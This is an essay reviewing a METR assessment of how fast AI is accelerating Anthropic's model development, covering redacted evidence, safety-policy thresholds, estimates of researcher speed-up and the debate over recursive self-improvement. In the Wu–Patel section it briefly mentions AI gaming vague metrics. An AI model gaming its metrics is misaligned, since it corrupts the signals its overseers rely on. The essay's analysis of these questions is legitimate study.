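METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic as a whole was improving its models, instead of setting tasks for AI. The equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR staff were at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment in detail.

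METR is funded by donations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. At that rate, the company made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. The estimate changes a lot with the choice of models and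 method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including recent internal ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| An earlier estimate, without the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR also says that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated (the models already get most of the questions right), which makes recent progress harder to measure. Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out.

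METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. Lifland and colleagues used this guess to calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Using the 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers instead would give a speed-up from AI of only 1.3-fold. Other factors probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025, and METR can't rule out that the earlier period was unusually slow.

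METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It reviewed Anthropic's data on training compute, where a change large enough to explain the acceleration should be easy to see. If training compute had been growing fivefold a year, like that of leading language models in general, and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute would have grown 15-fold a year. Since the capabilities index rises by about the same amount for every tenfold gain in effective compute, doubling the pace of the index's rise would take 225-fold growth a year. If algorithms still improved threefold, training compute would have to grow 75-fold a year instead of fivefold.

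This counts against the idea that more training compute alone explains the recent acceleration, although growing training compute still contributed to the ordinary pace of progress. Compute also mattered in another way, because Claude needs inference compute to do research. If METR is right about the 80%, chips that run AI workers were already speeding up the research. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part before METR had reached a conclusion.

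The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the reasons for giving AI most of the credit are also redacted. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the full version. We therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to it might not settle the matter.

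Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less definite in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

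METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks the company has now passed the threshold of two. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can say exactly when it did, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless.

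### Faster work or better decisions

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra's estimate of how much assumes that algorithms and training compute each supplied half of the earlier progress. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute have equal weight and σ is 1, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour.

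Cotra's range at this step is four to nine times. She raises it to roughly ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The higher estimate agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who now say internal models make them about twelve times as productive. The figure was four in the earlier survey that Cunningham and colleagues used. Cotra compares the effect to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

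The calculation assumes that researchers choose their experiments no better than before. If AI had instead doubled their research taste as *TasteVal* measures it, making the same chips as useful for experiments as twice as many chips, the labour would need to be only 4.5 times as productive to give the same result. Both combinations double the pace of progress, so we can't tell from METR's estimate whether AI has improved the direction of research or only its speed.

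The interviews give a better indication. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it could soon. If that is right, most of the 26% that Claude led was probably either less important or closely supervised. Given this, the failures in the NeurIPS projects and the useless evaluations, most of the speed-up so far more likely came from faster work under human direction.

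But human direction may not hold back progress for long. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation, in which each gain in AI's ability speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if human directors can keep up with researchers working ten or a hundred times as fast, or if AI takes over the directing in time, as Lifland and colleagues expect.

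None of these studies shows that scaling alone is producing the ability to direct research, because successive models differ in data and algorithms as well as training compute. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from compute. A clean test would be to train several models by the same method with different amounts of compute, give them the same open-ended questions, and have experts judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study on more papers with newer models, which should show whether judgement is improving but not why.

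The way developers train models gives some reason to doubt that judgement will improve as fast as coding. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America says this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. More compute for this kind of training therefore mostly gives a model practice at tasks it is already good at. The most important unknown is probably how far that practice carries over to other tasks.

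### Whether AI research supplies its own scores

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks AI research is one of the easier subjects to automate. His *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) answers a reader who found current AI much less useful at work than his forecast implied. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. His example is that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit videos for his podcast. However, he argues that programs can check many results in AI research, as they can in mathematics, so AI could become very good at AI research first. It could then make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and broader abilities would follow.

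Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define a metric before AI can improve it. She argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into metrics that AI can't game, and that Patel had skipped over this.

Patel replied that good metrics already exist. One is the prediction error on text that the model hasn't seen, which is the basis of progress in pretraining. Others could work for any kind of AI, such as how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or how quickly it could work out general relativity if its training data ended in 1700. Patel also argued that an improvement on one metric often helps with other tasks. Researchers invented the Transformer to translate text, and it also works well for generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and those methods now help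 in many other fields.

The examples show that a method developed to improve one score can be useful for much more. They are weaker evidence that a search for higher scores would find such methods, because people chose those problems and recognised how general the solutions were. Some of the proposed metrics would also be slow or expensive to measure. If every test of an AI's ability to discover relativity required training a new model on old texts, the AI would get very few results to learn from.

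Metrics also stop being useful over time, as Anthropic's saturated benchmarks show. Someone then has to design new ones, and METR's staff found nothing useful among the evaluations that AI designed. This supports Wu, whose objection is about this ability. Patel's scenario might still work for some time if people supply the metrics and AI does the rest, but people would then be directing the acceleration.

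Wu's other point was that progress needs data as well as metrics. Patel responds by citing the experiment with Han, in which better training data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because of better methods for filtering and generating text, which machine learning researchers can develop without being experts in the text's subject. AI that can do those researchers' work could therefore probably improve the data too. That seems plausible for this kind of training data, but the experiment provides little evidence about data for teaching research judgement.

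### What the "self" in self-improvement is

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. An improvement loop needs a signal to replace human judgement, and something has to produce that signal and change it when it stops being useful. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same choices unless something adds variety. Salvaggio's main example is the NeurIPS projects, in which the agents kept pursuing directions that had clearly failed.

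Every experiment gives AI research new information from outside, so the comparison with a microphone is misleading if it suggests otherwise. An agent that judged its experiments well could use that information to correct itself. Kirgis's agents received accurate criticism from other AIs but didn't act on it. They lacked the ability to change course, which they might gain with better training, so their failure doesn't show that a research loop without people must break down.

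The question about the "self" is still useful, because whether AI is improving itself depends on what we count as the self. If the self is only the model, then a model that writes code for its successor is only partly improving itself, since people choose much of what the code is for. If the self is the whole company, including its staff, models and chips, then self-improvement began long before AI could write code, as Kitchen observed of chip designers in 1996. METR measured the progress of a whole company. To show that models now improve themselves without people, somebody would have to remove the people from the research and find that the models kept improving at the same rate. Nobody has reported such a result for the most important parts of model training.
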